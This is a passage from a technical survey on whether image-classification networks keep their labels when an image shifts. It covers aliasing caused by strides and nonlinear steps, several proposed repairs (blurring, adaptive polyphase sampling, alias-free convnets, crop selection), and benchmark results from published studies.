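GeoRobust also estimates how low accuracy could go if the search has missed something. This estimate was 31.1% for ResNet-50, so the true worst case could be well below 54.0%. The estimate uses the steepest slope among the points tested, and a steeper one may exist elsewhere. Stricter methods calculate bounds on every pixel's value over a range of transformations, then use them to prove that the label can't change. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise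 Linear Approximation*, tightened these bounds and settled up to 32% more test cases than earlier methods on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The best recent result for shifts alone is from *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), which tested all 169 cyclic shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for XCiT-Small, a standard transformer, but only from 81.8% to 81.3% for a version redesigned to avoid aliasing.

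Making a network more tolerant of shifts doesn't necessarily make it more tolerant of rotation. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) changed the pooling in a convolutional network and made it much more tolerant of shifts. The modified versions did no better than the original under rotation, and some did worse.

It is hard to judge how other recent repairs perform in the worst case. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* leaves the classifier unchanged and searches for a rotation, scale or shear that makes the incoming image look more like the training data. It alters only images that look unusual, because straightening an already straight image can do harm. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, trained networks to rely on the same parts of an object before and after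 a transformation. Mean accuracy on transformed ImageNet images rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B. A mean can rise by half a point without any change in the number of images that the network misclassifies under at least one transformation.

Gradient search has also proved weak outside classification. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image and calculates the aircraft's position from them. They rotated the images as if the aircraft were banking and counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. Gradient search found no more failures than random search, and fewer when they also varied the contrast. GeoRobust found the most in both tests. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate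 changes of contrast, it raised the median error above 1,000 metres within two seconds per image, while gradient search levelled off at about 500 metres.

An engineer who relied on gradient search would therefore have judged the system much safer than it was. Within about 2,600 metres of the runway, GeoRobust needed rotations of only about 15 degrees to make the system fail on more than 90% of the images, which Theau and Ducoffe associate with heavy turbulence and tight approach manoeuvres. In most distance ranges, gradient search didn't reach that failure rate even at 45 degrees.

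## A shift of one pixel

Engstrom and colleagues tried up to 775 settings on an image to find one that made the network misclassify it. Azulay and Weiss moved each test image by one pixel, without searching, and counted how often the predicted label changed. The main figures here come from the much revised 2019 version of their work, which they first released in 2018.

They tested six networks that other groups had already trained on ImageNet, including versions of VGG16 (an older design with 16 layers), ResNet-50 and the much deeper InceptionResNetV2. From each of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, they made pairs of pictures in four ways. The first two were the moving crop and the shrunken photograph embedded in a black canvas, both described earlier. In the third, a simple program filled the canvas with colours estimated from the nearby picture (inpainting), so that no hard black edge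 remained. In the fourth, the two embedded copies differed by one pixel in size instead of position.

### How often the label changed

The two crops got different labels for roughly 5 to 14% of the images, depending on the network. Rates for the embedded pictures were much higher, up to about 30%. These are failure rates for an arbitrary small shift, not for the shift most likely to cause errors.

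Some of the changes reflect only small shifts in probability. If a network gives one breed of terrier a probability of 41% and a similar breed 40%, almost any disturbance can reverse their order. But near-ties don't explain all the changes. InceptionResNetV2's score for the correct class drops abruptly in one example when a polar bear in a film moves slightly between frames, and in another when a bottle of lotion becomes very slightly larger.

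Held-out accuracy does not reveal the problem. A crop shifted by one pixel is as ordinary a picture as the original, so a network should have almost the same accuracy on shifted and unshifted crops. About as many labels change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, as with the cup and the boat in Model Q's column of the earlier table.

A more accurate network can be less stable when an image moves. In the 2018 version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss moved 200 embedded images step by step and counted how often a single step moved the correct class into or out of the network's five highest-scoring labels. This happened more often with ResNet-50 (75.9% accurate on ordinary images) and InceptionResNetV2 (80.4%) than with VGG16 (71.5%). Three networks that differ in many ways can't establish a general rule, and later networks do not follow this pattern.

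Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the crop test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed inside the frame in every crop. The models they tested included ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. The table gives the percentage of images whose label changed after a random one-pixel shift and after the most damaging one.

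| Network | Accuracy | Changed, random shift | Changed, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 5.5 | 13.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 78.3 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 83.5 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

ResNet-50's 5.5% agrees well with the earlier crop results. Except for the small ConvNeXt, the newer networks changed their labels less than half as often as ResNet-50. The more accurate networks were also more stable here, which is partly to be expected because two correct labels always agree.

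Internal representations were less stable than labels. Shifman and Weiss used each network's representation to find the picture most similar to a query picture among about 1,300 of the same class. With DINOv2, a random one-pixel shift of the query changed the result in 15% of cases, and the worst one-pixel shift changed it in 38%. This is a severe test, because two pictures that are almost equally similar to the query can swap ranks after a very small change. The instability matters mainly to people who use such a network to search or compare images.

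The problem has not disappeared from standard designs since then. In the tests in *Alias-Free ViT*, a small standard transformer changed its label after 16.3% of random cyclic shifts by whole pixels. (The shifts were of a different kind, so this can't be compared directly with the figures in the table.)

### How stride breaks the proof

ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 both end with global average pooling, but they also use strides larger than one in several layers. The first section's argument, that adding up a feature map gives the same total wherever the object is, assumes a stride of one, so it does not show that these networks are unaffected by a shift.

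In the earlier example, the responses 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0 sum to 4, and so do the shifted responses 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0. If the next layer has a stride of two, it keeps only the first, third and fifth values. From the original responses it keeps 0, 3, 0, which sum to 3, and from the shifted ones it keeps 0, 0, 1, which sum to 1. The pattern is the same, but the layer now skips the 3. If the image moves one more place, the sum is 3 again.

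*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* shows the same effect in a small network for handwritten digits that used local pooling followed by global average pooling. With pooling windows two pixels wide, accuracy peaked when the digit had moved by a multiple of two pixels and dipped in between. With windows three and four pixels wide, the peaks came at multiples of three and four pixels, respectively. Because accuracy recovered at regular intervals, the digit's distance from the centre cannot alone explain the dips.

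The strides of successive layers multiply. Five layers with a stride of two have a combined stride of 2⁵ = 32, so neighbouring values in the last map correspond to positions 32 pixels apart in the image. Azulay and Weiss give the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2 as 45. Its structure guarantees an exactly shifted feature map only if the image moves by a multiple of 45 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one in 45² = 2,025 possible shifts.

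With global pooling, the output stays the same as long as the sum of the map does, even if the map doesn't shift exactly. This can happen even with a large stride if the responses vary smoothly from place to place. By the sampling theorem, samples taken every s places capture a pattern completely if its finest ripples are more than 2s places long. With a stride of two, the ripples have to be longer than four places. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has ripples two places long, and keeping every second value turns it into either 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1, depending on where the sampling starts. This effect, called aliasing, makes fine stripes look like a uniform area after sampling, and a one-pixel shift turns that area from black to white.

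Azulay and Weiss call a feature detector "shiftable" if its response at every position x can be worked out from its responses at the sampling points xᵢ alone. In symbols,

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ),

where B is a fixed curve that spreads each sampled value over its surroundings. By the sampling theorem, a response with no ripples too fine for the grid is shiftable.

They then prove that global pooling over the sampling points is invariant to translation for any shiftable response. The proof starts from the sum over all positions and replaces r(x) with the formula above:

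Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

The last step works because Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) adds up the whole curve B, so the total K is the same wherever the curve is centred. The sum over the sampling points is therefore the sum over all positions divided by K. Shifting the image doesn't change the sum over all positions, so it doesn't change the sum over the sampling points, even though the individual samples change.

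### Why blurring is not enough

The theorem suggests a remedy, which is to blur each feature map before sampling it. In a purely linear system, where every operation is a weighted sum, this would be sufficient, because later weighted sums can't bring back detail that the blur has removed. Neural networks also contain nonlinear steps, and those can. The commonest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

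ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

Before this step, the layer adds a learned number, the bias, so that the unit responds only to values above some threshold.

In a small numerical example, Azulay and Weiss take a row of zeros containing a single 1, and a copy of that row shifted one place to the left. They blur both rows with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every second value, and apply a ReLU with a threshold of 5.

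| Step | Original row | Sum | Shifted row | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| ReLU(x − 5) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

After blurring and sampling, the individual values differ but both rows still sum to 8. After the ReLU, the original row has vanished and the shifted row has not. (The table in the paper has 0 and 6 as the final sums. Those are the results of leaving values above 5 unchanged, whereas ReLU(x − 5) also subtracts the 5. The sums differ in both cases.)

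Swapping the last two steps makes the reason easier to see. This doesn't change the result, because the ReLU treats each value separately. The ReLU turns the blurred original row, 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, into 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which is the row before blurring. With the blur undone, the sampling either keeps the 1 or skips it.

A better blur wouldn't prevent this. The weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 only weaken most of the fine detail, so Azulay and Weiss repeat the example with an ideal filter, which removes everything too fine for the grid and leaves the rest unchanged. After sampling, one row is a single 1 among zeros, and the largest values in the other are two neighbours of about 0.64. Both rows sum to 1, but any threshold between 0.64 and 1 eliminates the second row and leaves part of the first.

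Whether a network with strides is invariant therefore depends on its learned weights and biases. Its design alone can't guarantee invariance, even with a blur before every stride. Networks that other researchers had redesigned this way still changed some labels after a one-pixel shift.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss shifted ten images and counted how often the total of a randomly chosen feature map in a trained network changed by more than 20% of its mean. Such changes became more common in deeper layers of ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2, while VGG16's maps stayed closer to shiftable. Azulay and Weiss point out that pooling blurs a map to some extent, and that VGG16 has five pooling operations among its 16 layers whereas ResNet-50 has only one among its 50 intermediate layers. Ten images is a small sample, but the result fits the theory and the greater instability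 of the two deeper networks.

Vision transformers have a similar weakness at their first step. Their patches don't overlap and are often 16 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift moves some of the content of every patch into its neighbour. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this patch grid as a distinct source of aliasing. Shifman and Weiss saw its effect in DINOv2, whose probability for the correct class rose and fell periodically as they moved the crop sideways.

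### Why augmentation did not teach the invariance

A network with strides could still learn to be invariant, for instance through filters that produce smooth feature maps. Training seems to encourage this. All the networks in the test were trained on random crops, so a photograph was as likely to appear in one position as one pixel away, always with the same label.

One obstacle is that some layers cannot blur. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues examined the shortcuts in ResNet-50 in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021). These connections carry a feature map past several layers and add it back in further on. Where the map has to shrink, the shortcut uses a one-by-one filter with a stride of two, which discards three quarters of the positions. Blurring mixes neighbouring values, and a one-by-one filter covers no neighbours, so the shortcut cannot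 smooth the map first, whatever its weights. Earlier layers could smooth it instead, as the group acknowledges, but only by removing detail that other parts of the network may need.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss attributed the lack of invariance to the number of ways an object can line up with the sampling grid. With a combined stride of 45, there are 2,025 such alignments, and they argued that a network would have to see every training image in all of them to become completely invariant. A standard training run of 90 passes through ImageNet provides only 90 random crops of each photograph. But their argument assumes that a network learns nothing about one alignment from another, and later experiments with very small crops contradict that assumption.

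The 2019 version has a better explanation. Training rewards a network only for labelling the training images correctly in all their crops, so the network can bring its training error to zero by becoming invariant on those photographs alone. It will probably also be invariant on photographs that resemble them, but there is no reason to expect this for pictures that don't. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point mathematically, showing that a function can have a low average loss over transformed copies without being invariant. In that paper's experiments too, the learned invariance failed outside the training distribution.

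How much this matters depends on how varied the training photographs are, and ImageNet's are strongly affected by photographer's bias. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in the pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all showed the face close up and near the centre. For the whole dataset, they measured each object's position and size by the centre and height of the box that ImageNet's makers had drawn around it. In more than 900 of the 1,000 classes, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that positions and sizes were evenly spread (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

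That test is weaker evidence than it seems from the p-values. An object that fills most of the frame must have its centre near the middle, whatever the photographer intended, and with hundreds of pictures per class even a slight bias gives a very small p-value. The terrier measurements are more informative because they show how narrow the range can be.

If networks learn invariance only for pictures like those in training, they should become less stable as the pictures become less familiar. Azulay and Weiss tested this prediction by changing the size of the embedded pictures. At about 220 pixels, close to the standard input size for most of the networks, shifting or resizing the picture by one pixel changed the label about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the same one-pixel changes altered the label about 30% of the time for the more modern networks.

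They then measured familiarity directly by finding the ten training images most similar to each of 1,000 test images, based on the correlation between their ResNet-50 features. They called a test image typical if these ten neighbours were very similar to it. A close-up of a dog's face scored high, while the same kind of dog at a distance among other objects scored low. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical images, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time.

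Atypical images are also likely to be difficult, and networks may change their labels for such images simply because their confidence is low. Azulay and Weiss tested whether one network's confidence in its label also predicted how much other networks' labels would change. It did, but apparently less well than typicality. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it overlaps too much with typicality to separate the two cleanly. Azulay and Weiss measured similarity with ResNet-50, one of the networks in the test, but VGG16 and InceptionResNetV2 showed much the same pattern.

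Other studies have also found that the training photographs matter more than the augmentation. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) measured how far shifting an image moved a network's internal representation, relative to the distance between the representations of two unrelated images. Training on ImageNet made ResNet-18 and a vision transformer considerably more invariant to translation, and the standard random crops added only a little more.

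Training on shifted copies made ResNet-18 more accurate. It labelled 63.5% of ordinary test images correctly without augmentation, 69.1% with random shifts of up to 30% of the image's width and height, and 70.1% with the full crop-and-resize procedure. Bouchacourt and colleagues found the gain from shifts surprising, because a network that was already invariant to translation should have had little to learn from shifted copies. But large shifts also push parts of the picture out of the frame, so some of the gain may have come from training on incomplete objects.

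### Were the test pictures too strange?

The 30% figure comes from a test that changed more than the object's position, because it placed shrunken photographs on a black or inpainted canvas. Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, points out that the networks had trained on ordinary ImageNet images, without such canvases, and that shrinking the photographs also removed detail. The networks' instability might therefore be a reaction to the unusual pictures.

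How much this matters depends on which claim the test is meant to check. Full invariance, as Azulay and Weiss define it, covers every pattern, including strange ones. People had expected convolution and pooling to provide full invariance, and a single pattern whose label changes when it moves is enough to show that they don't. Both pictures in each pair had the same canvas and the same loss of detail, so these can't explain why the labels differed.

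The networks are partly invariant only for pictures like their training images, so the objection is correct here. The rates for embedded pictures exaggerate how often a shift would change the label of an ordinary photograph. The 5 to 14% from the crop test is the better estimate because the networks were trained on the same kind of crop.

Networks can also fail often without an unusual canvas. The typicality experiment used the crop procedure, with no canvas and no shrinking, and its least typical images were ordinary ImageNet photographs. The predicted labels for these images still changed nearly 30% of the time. The photographs belong to an i.i.d. test set, so networks can be unstable on a recognisable part of the distribution on which developers measure accuracy, and the average over all crops doesn't show this.

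Gunasekar also removed the mismatch in another experiment by giving every CIFAR-10 image, in both training and testing, an eight-pixel border in the dataset's average colour. The picture could then move up to eight pixels in any direction without losing content or being placed on an unfamiliar canvas. A version of ResNet-18 trained without augmentation scored 91.5% at its best position and 88.0% at its worst. The same design scored between 95.6% and 96.0% at every position, even eight pixels from the centre, after training with mirror images and random shifts of up to four pixels. Even one-pixel shifts in training made convolutional networks more robust, so the argument from 2,025 alignments looks too pessimistic.

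These are average accuracies, which can stay steady even when the predicted labels of individual images change. Few labels can change when accuracy is this high. If a network is wrong on 4.0% of images at one position and 4.4% at another, its labels can differ between the two positions for at most 8.4% of images, because it labels all the others correctly both times. This limit is of little use for a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, whose labels could differ for up to 48% of images.

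Azulay and Weiss were more pessimistic after their own CIFAR-10 experiment, in which they saw no sign that the networks had learned translation invariance in general. They trained one ResNet-50 without augmentation, one on images shrunk and moved around on a black background, and one on images enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation made the labels more stable mainly for images of the kind and size it had produced.

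The two results are compatible. Gunasekar's test pictures had the same size and border as the training pictures and differed only in how far they had moved, while Azulay and Weiss also changed the kind of picture. Augmentation with short shifts seems to help much more with longer shifts of familiar kinds of picture than with unfamiliar kinds. This comparison doesn't settle how networks cope with much larger displacements.

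Learned invariance may not always stop so abruptly. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that networks trained with rotated images kept some invariance to rotation on data from other distributions, though the effect was mild. Where invariance is critical, the paper recommends building it into the network as the safer choice.

### A network without stride

The most direct way to avoid aliasing is to keep every position. Azulay and Weiss trained two networks on CIFAR-10, both modelled on AlexNet, an early and fairly shallow convolutional network. One used strides as normal and the other had none. Both reached about 80% accuracy, so removing the strides did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test images.

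They then tested both networks on resized pictures on a black background, at sizes absent from the stride-free network's training data. Moving a picture by one pixel never changed the stride-free network's output. This is full invariance, since it holds for unfamiliar pictures as well as familiar ones, and the network did not have to learn it. A resized picture that the network misclassifies therefore gets the same wrong label wherever it is in the frame. The black background matters because a realistic shift would also move parts of the scene into or out of the frame.

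The drawback is the amount of computation. It is manageable for CIFAR-10 because the images are only 32 pixels wide. ResNet-50 takes images 224 pixels wide and reduces them to final maps of 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Without strides, those maps would have 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions, and the last layers would need 1,024 times as much computation for every image. Azulay and Weiss judged this infeasible for larger images, although they noted that other researchers had found ways to reduce the computation.

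## Networks redesigned to withstand shifts

A network without strides needs too much computation for large images, so researchers have looked for ways to keep the strides and reduce the sensitivity to shifts that they cause. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) attributes this sensitivity to aliasing and to the fixed positions at which a layer with a stride samples its input. Some methods reduce the aliasing, and others change where the layer samples.

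### Blurring before sampling

The simplest fix is to blur a feature map before discarding part of it. Early networks did this with average pooling, but most later ones used max-pooling, which gave higher accuracy. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) combined max-pooling with blurring. Max-pooling with a stride of two finds the largest value in the neighbourhood of every position, then keeps every second result. Only the second step causes aliasing, so Zhang added a blur just before it.

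Zhang's example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, with its ends joined. Taking the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The table shows the values left after keeping every second one, for this row and for a copy shifted by one place. The blur uses the weights 1, 2 and 1, each divided by four.

| Method | Original row | Sum | Shifted row | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
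| No blur | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 3 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 3 |

With the blur, the sums are equal and the individual values are closer but not identical. Similarly, a convolutional layer with a stride of two is changed to compute its output at every position, apply the ReLU, blur the result and then keep every second value.

Zhang retrained several ImageNet networks with blurs of two, three and five weights, and measured consistency, or how often a network gave the same label to two random crops of the same photograph. The widest blur raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%, which removed about a fifth of the label changes. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. The same blur also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, which was surprising because blurring discards detail. In short clips of a slowly rotating or growing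 picture, the blurred network's label changed between frames about a sixth less often, although Zhang had not designed it for those changes.

On CIFAR-10 the gains were larger. A VGG network trained without shifted images had a consistency of 88.1%, and a seven-weight blur raised this to 98.1%. Training on shifted images without the blur gave 96.6%, and using both gave 98.8%. When Zhang let training adjust the blur weights, starting from the fixed ones, accuracy held up but the consistency of the five-weight version fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Ordinary training rewards correct labels, and this was evidently not enough to preserve the blur.

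Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks with their own one-pixel shifts and found a fairly small improvement. When shrunken pictures were placed on a canvas, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. With ordinary crops, it changed the label of the least typical photographs up to 20% of the time. They attribute these changes to the nonlinear steps after the blur, which can bring back fine detail. Zhang had also left the first stride of ResNet-50 unblurred, because computing that layer at every position would take a lot of computation, so some aliasing remained there.

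Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that Zhang had put the blur in the wrong place. Blurring after the ReLU removes fine detail that the ReLU has just created and later filters could still use. They instead blurred straight after the convolution, just before discarding values, and only in layers that can't learn to blur. Their version used fewer and smaller blurs than Zhang's and was more accurate on both ordinary and corrupted images. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) added a small module that predicts separate blur weights for each part of the image. None of these versions guarantees that the label stays the same when the image shifts.

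### Choosing the sampling positions from the image

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, changed the sampling positions without reducing the aliasing. A layer with a stride of two can keep either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered values in a row, and ordinary layers always keep the same set. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), keeps the set with the larger sum of squares.

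Suppose a feature map contains a smooth wave, sampled at four positions numbered 0 to 3, with the ends joined. The table shows the samples after the wave moves by a whole pixel and by half a pixel. The half-pixel values come from ideal interpolation, so they describe the same wave.

| Row | Even positions (sum of squares) | Odd positions (sum of squares) | APS keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 2, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 0 (4) | 1, 1 (2) | 2, 0 |
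| One-pixel shift: 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1 (2) | 2, 0 (4) | 2, 0 |
| Half-pixel shift: 1.71, 1.71, 0.29, 0.29 | 1.71, 0.29 (3) | 1.71, 0.29 (3) | 1.71, 0.29 |

The one-pixel shift moves the values 2, 0 from the even positions to the odd ones, and APS still selects them. An ordinary layer, which always keeps the even positions, would have kept 2, 0 from the original row and 1, 1 from the shifted one. After a longer whole-pixel shift, APS may keep the same values but in shifted positions. Later convolutions preserve that shift, and global average pooling removes it at the end.

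After the half-pixel shift, the peak of the wave lies between two pixels, so neither set contains a 2 for APS to select. The two sets tie, but they are identical, so it doesn't matter which one APS keeps. Each of the three results sums to 2, so pooling them immediately would hide the difference. If the next step is instead a ReLU with a threshold of 1.8, the first two rows produce 0.2 and the third produces 0.

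An image has four possible sets of sampling positions at a stride of two, and s² at a stride of s. APS sums the squared values in each set across all feature maps in the layer and uses the same positions for every map. The invariance is not lost in the nonlinear steps, unlike the benefit of a blur, because a ReLU gives identical outputs for identical inputs.

With cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels on ImageNet, a standard ResNet-18 had a consistency of 80.4%. The widest blur raised it to 87.9%, and APS raised it to 100%. APS also raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. Chaman and Dokmanić trained these networks without shifted images, and on CIFAR-10 the APS networks were perfectly consistent even before training.

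A network can be perfectly consistent on unfamiliar images and still label many of them wrongly. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, the consistency of a ResNet-18 trained on shifted images fell from 97.8% to 84.9%, while the APS version stayed at 100%. But the APS version labelled only 44.8% of the upside-down images correctly, about the same as the other network.

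The guarantee also depends on treating opposite edges of the image as joined. A filter at the edge needs values from beyond the image, which ordinary networks fill in with zeros. Chaman and Dokmanić had to make the filters wrap around to the opposite edge, as the shifted pixels do. They repeated the CIFAR-10 test with zero padding and crops that moved by up to three pixels. The consistency of ResNet-18 was 90.8% without a repair, 95.1% with the widest blur, 95.1% with APS and 96.3% with both. Small differences at the border spread inwards from layer to layer, and for this network APS alone no longer did better than blurring.

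The sum of squares is one possible rule for choosing the positions. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) states the general condition that a set's score must not change when its values shift. Learnable polyphase sampling meets this condition by scoring each set with a small stride-one network, which is trained together with the classifier. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 reached 69.1% accuracy with this method and 67.6% using APS with a blur, and both had perfect consistency.

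### Removing the aliasing from nonlinear steps

A moving camera rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels, so invariance to whole-pixel shifts doesn't cover most real movements. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) aimed to extend invariance to fractional shifts by removing aliasing from every step of the network, including the nonlinear ones.

The difficulty with a ReLU is its sharp corner, which creates ripples of unlimited fineness. No grid is fine enough to capture them all. A polynomial creates only a limited amount of new detail. Squaring a wave, for instance, gives

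cos²(t) = ½ + ½ cos(2t),

which contains nothing finer than a wave of twice the frequency. A polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d. The alias-free convolutional network (AFC) therefore replaces the usual nonlinear function with a polynomial and applies it in four steps:

1. Resample the feature map on a grid that is (d + 1)/2 times finer.
2. Apply the polynomial to every value.
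3. Remove all detail too fine for the original grid.
4. Return to the original grid.

To see where (d + 1)/2 comes from, let the highest frequency that the original grid can hold be 1. A grid z times finer can hold frequencies up to z, and the polynomial creates frequencies up to d. A frequency f that is too high for the finer grid shows up falsely as 2z − f, so the lowest false frequency is 2z − d. Step 3 removes everything above 1, so the false frequencies do no harm as long as 2z − d is at least 1, that is, as long as z is at least (d + 1)/2.

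Michaeli and colleagues built AFC from a small ConvNeXt. They used the polynomial a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with learned coefficients, and placed an ideal blur before every stride. They also had to change the normalisation, which keeps the values in a feature map within a convenient range. ConvNeXt divides the values at each pixel by a different number, which is another nonlinear operation that causes aliasing, so AFC divides a whole layer by one number instead.

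The table compares three versions of the network on ImageNet under cyclic shifts, with results in per cent. In the last two columns, an image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly at every shift on a grid that extends about 31 pixels in each direction.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shift | Consistency, half-pixel shift | Worst case, whole pixels | Worst case, half pixels |
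|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.1 | 94.8 | 92.0 | 76.6 | 73.7 |
| ConvNeXt with APS | 82.1 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 82.1 | 79.7 |
| AFC | 81.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

APS hardly helped with a random half-pixel shift, as the wave example suggests. In a search over many fractional shifts of up to one pixel, it did worse than the unmodified network, with 76.3% of images still classified correctly compared with 77.8%. AFC stayed at 81.0%.

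Michaeli and colleagues made their changes one at a time, which shows how much each contributed. With polynomials, ideal blurs and the new normalisation, half-pixel consistency reached 97.0%. Adding the finer grid around the polynomial brought it to 100%. This supports Azulay and Weiss's argument that blurring can't make a network fully invariant to shifts while the nonlinear steps still cause aliasing.

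AFC lost about one point of accuracy, which Michaeli and colleagues attribute mainly to the new normalisation. Training it took 418 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 84 for the standard network and 93 for APS, and classifying an image took more than six times as long as with the standard network. The researchers expect that better-optimised code would remove much of the difference in speed.

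The guarantee for AFC is again limited to cyclic shifts, which are realistic in a few settings. If an object lies on a plain background, moving it looks the same as cyclically shifting the whole picture, and Michaeli and colleagues give retinal scans as an example. A panoramic camera on a car produces images whose left and right edges meet. In most photographs, however, a shift moves some of the scene out of the frame and brings something else in. No network can be invariant to every such shift, because the object itself may leave the frame.

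### Shifts that bring in new scenery

Michaeli and colleagues also tested AFC outside the conditions of the proof by moving the crop within a larger photograph, as in the one-pixel tests. AFC kept some of its advantage. When they searched all shifts of up to ten pixels for the worst one, it was 2.9 points more accurate than the standard network and 2 points more than APS.

Shifman and Weiss examined realistic shifts more closely. Their crops were 224 pixels wide and moved within photographs 256 pixels wide. One of their two measures was consistency. The other, which they call adversarial robustness, is the share of images whose output survives every allowed shift:

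R(f) = P[f(Tx) = f(x) for every T in 𝒯].

This measure resembles worst-case accuracy, but it doesn't depend on whether the original output was right. Shifman and Weiss applied both measures to the predicted label and to the retrieval of the most similar picture.

Besides the networks whose labels the previous section compared, they tested AFC and OpenCLIP, a transformer trained on two billion pairs of images and texts. The table gives the percentage of images for which the output changed. (OpenCLIP's labels came from a vote among similar training images and the others' from a trained final layer, so its label figures are not strictly comparable.)

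| Network | Retrieval, random one-pixel shift | Retrieval, worst one-pixel shift | Label, worst one-pixel shift | Label, worst shift up to nine pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.0 | 53.7 | 13.6 | 30.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 16.9 | 40.8 | 10.2 | 24.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 13.7 | 34.4 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 18.0 | 43.0 | 14.6 | 34.8 |
| DINOv2 | 15.2 | 37.6 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| AFC | 3.5 | 10.2 | 2.7 | 12.3 |

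According to the paper's summary, a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of test images in the best models. That figure is for retrieval under the worst one-pixel shift. For DINOv2 it is about 38%, but a search over the same shifts found a label change for only about 6.5% of images.

AFC was by far the most stable network under one-pixel shifts, although its design does not guarantee a stable label when new scenery enters the crop. The worst one-pixel shift changed AFC's label about a quarter as often as that of ConvNeXt-T, the design it came from. AFC's lead shrank with longer shifts, which bring in more new scenery, and preventing aliasing does not offset the effect of new scenery. When the search could move the crop by up to nine pixels, the label changed for 12.3% of images with AFC and 14.4% with the larger ConvNeXt.

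### Choosing a crop before classifying

Shifman and Weiss's remedy, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, changes the input image rather than the network. It scores every possible smaller crop of the image and classifies only the one with the highest score. If it picks the same part of the scene before and after a shift, the classifier receives identical pixels and must give the same answer.

A crop's score must depend only on its own pixels, so that the same crop gets the same score wherever it lies in the frame, but the score does not have to identify the object. Suppose an image contains five overlapping crops in a row, with the scores 4, 1, 9, 3 and 7. After the camera moves by one pixel, the crop that scored 4 has left the frame and a new one has entered on the other side. The crop that scored 9 still has the highest score unless the new crop scores higher. Giving each crop a new random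 number in every image would fail, because the same crop's score would change between images.

One of the two scores that Shifman and Weiss used is close to random. They multiply the pixels of a crop by a fixed set of random weights, add up the products, divide the sum and keep the remainder. The other score uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which has positive weights in the middle and negative ones around them and responds to large blobs. With either score, the chosen crop must score higher than its eight neighbours and can't lie at the edge of the permitted range. Otherwise, smoothly varying scores might be highest at the edge, and the choice would move with the frame.

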